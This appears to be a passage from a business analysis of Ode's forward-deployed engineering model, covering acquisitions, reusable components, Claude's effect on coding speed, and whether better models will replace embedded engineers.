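Casper Studios employs about a dozen technical consultants, and its past clients include Netflix, Pepsi and several hedge funds, according to The State of AI, which cites The Information. Ode would need to buy 13 firms of that size to double its staff. OpenAI's Deployment Company gained about 150 people from a single purchase, but few firms that large are available to buy, and Ode's rivals want them too. Acquired engineers can also leave, especially if they joined their firm because it was small.

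Ode's growth may depend more on the kind of work Casper does than on Ode's headcount. Millward reports that Casper builds "skills, connectors and context" inside Anthropic's own products. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that Claude uses for a particular kind of task. Context is background information about the company, such as its policies and department names.

In the physician group, for example, a pod would build the system for prior authorisations, with its own review screen and tests. A Casper consultant might write a skill for appealing refusals, connect Claude to the shared calendar and show the office staff how to use both. The consultant's work takes days rather than months, and hundreds of employees can use the result. Taylor calls such requests a "long tail" of needs, meaning many small ones that would not each justify a pod.

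This work probably needs less engineering experience, so Ode could hire for it from a larger pool. It also has more competition, because many small firms in the Claude Partner Network do the same work, and customers can learn to write simple skills themselves.

### Reusing software between customers

If the reusable building blocks that Taylor and Siegel hope for saved 30% of the engineers' time, Ode could finish 190 products a year instead of 133. IBM's *Why today's conversation on forward deployed engineers is incomplete* also argues for "asset-driven delivery", in which engineers start from existing components. IBM sells this kind of service, so it has a reason to recommend it.

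Building a reusable tool takes longer at first. Suppose a tool that tracks changes in insurers' rules takes six weeks to build for one medical group. A version general enough for any group takes 12 weeks, plus one week to fit it to each customer. Two groups would take 12 weeks with separate tools and 14 with the general one. Three would take 18 weeks with separate tools and 15 with the general one, which saves another five weeks for each additional group. Ode therefore gains most from reuse if it does many projects in the same industry, but its known customers range from auditors to a garage-door company.

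Other firms will supply some components. Forrester reports that Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to contribute reusable skills and plugins for Claude Code, starting with insurance claims and lending advice. Ode may be able to use these instead of building its own, but its competitors may be able to use them too.

The parts that depend on how one company works are harder to reuse. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker describes how engineers from the firm Varick study finance departments. In one example, an employee passes a mismatch between an invoice and a purchase order to a particular colleague, which adds four days. A written description of the normal process might not mention this step. Another company will have different exceptions, so an engineer has to look for them there too.

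### Letting Claude write more of the code

Anthropic's own engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024, and Claude handles more than 80% of the code that goes into its products, according to PitchBook's analyst note on Anthropic's S-1. If Ode's engineers could also write code eight times as fast, the effect on their projects would depend on how much of the time they spend writing it:

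| Share of project time spent writing code | Time the project would take | Projects in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 34% of the original | 2.9 times as many |
| 50% | 56% | 1.8 times as many |
| 30% | 74% | 1.4 times as many |

Ode's staff engineers spend about 75% of their time coding, but that probably includes testing and reading failed cases. Husain's estimate that evaluation and error analysis take 60–80% of development time suggests that the bottom row applies. In that case, even if coding took no time, the engineers could do only 1.4 times as many projects, because they would still have to wait for access to databases and for clerks to correct drafts.

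Ode already has some of this gain. It tells applicants to "overuse AI", so its pace of two or three products a year presumably reflects heavy use of Claude. Further improvement has to come from better models or from giving Claude other parts of the job.

### Will better models make embedded engineers unnecessary?

Taylor and Siegel, who imagine an agent that learns the forward deployed engineer's job, say AI already automates part of it. Ode's project for LogicGate is a step in that direction, though it automates deployment work for only one well-understood product. The agent takes in recorded customer calls, PDFs and emails, then plans and applies the settings that LogicGate's staff used to work out by hand.

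A capable agent could also read a year of the physician group's requests, ask clerks why they made each correction, draft the test cases and improve its own instructions overnight. Models also need less engineering around them as they improve. If this continues, an office manager might describe the problem to Claude and receive a working system without a pod's help.

The usual reply is that companies would still need people to choose the right problem and get staff to work differently. Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from Uber. Forrester describes how the company sent 30 of its engineers most skilled with AI to sit in the finance, legal and human resources departments for two weeks at a time. Over two months, 16 small teams observed the work and automated parts of it. Financial pacing reports then took ten minutes instead of two days, and allocating money across 150 cities took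 30 minutes instead of 15 hours. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, said nobody could have automated these processes from diagrams or documentation.

Uber's teams show that observing the work was useful, but there was no comparison with an agent that interviewed the same employees. The teams also used Uber's own engineers and needed only two weeks at a time, far less than a typical Ode project. Forrester concludes that outside engineers are temporary help until companies employ their own permanent teams. That seems plausible for large companies, but the physician group would struggle to hire and keep even one such engineer.

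Anthropic and OpenAI had more openings for forward deployed engineers in November 2026 than ever before, according to Barron's. Both companies know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, so they would have little reason to hire at this rate if they expected those models to do the job within months. They might still hire this many if they expected that to happen in three years, since an engineer can win a lot of business before then.

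Changing how people work looks harder to automate than coding. If the new system requires doctors to answer questions while the patient is still in the room, someone has to persuade them, and a manager has to decide what happens if they refuse. Claude can prepare the arguments and training material, but neither Claude nor an Ode engineer has authority over the doctors, which is why Taylor and Siegel want the customer's senior managers to support a project from the start.

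Not all of these remaining tasks require an engineer. As Claude takes over more of the programming, an experienced clinic manager might do them better than a former startup founder. Ode could then recruit from a much larger group, but its team of senior engineers would be less of an advantage over consulting firms.

Over the next few years, pods seem more likely to become smaller and faster than to disappear. A three-person team that costs $375,000 over six months costs $125,000 over two, so Ode could make a profit at a price the physician group can afford. Faster projects would also let the same engineers serve more customers, including many mid-sized companies for which a project is too expensive today.
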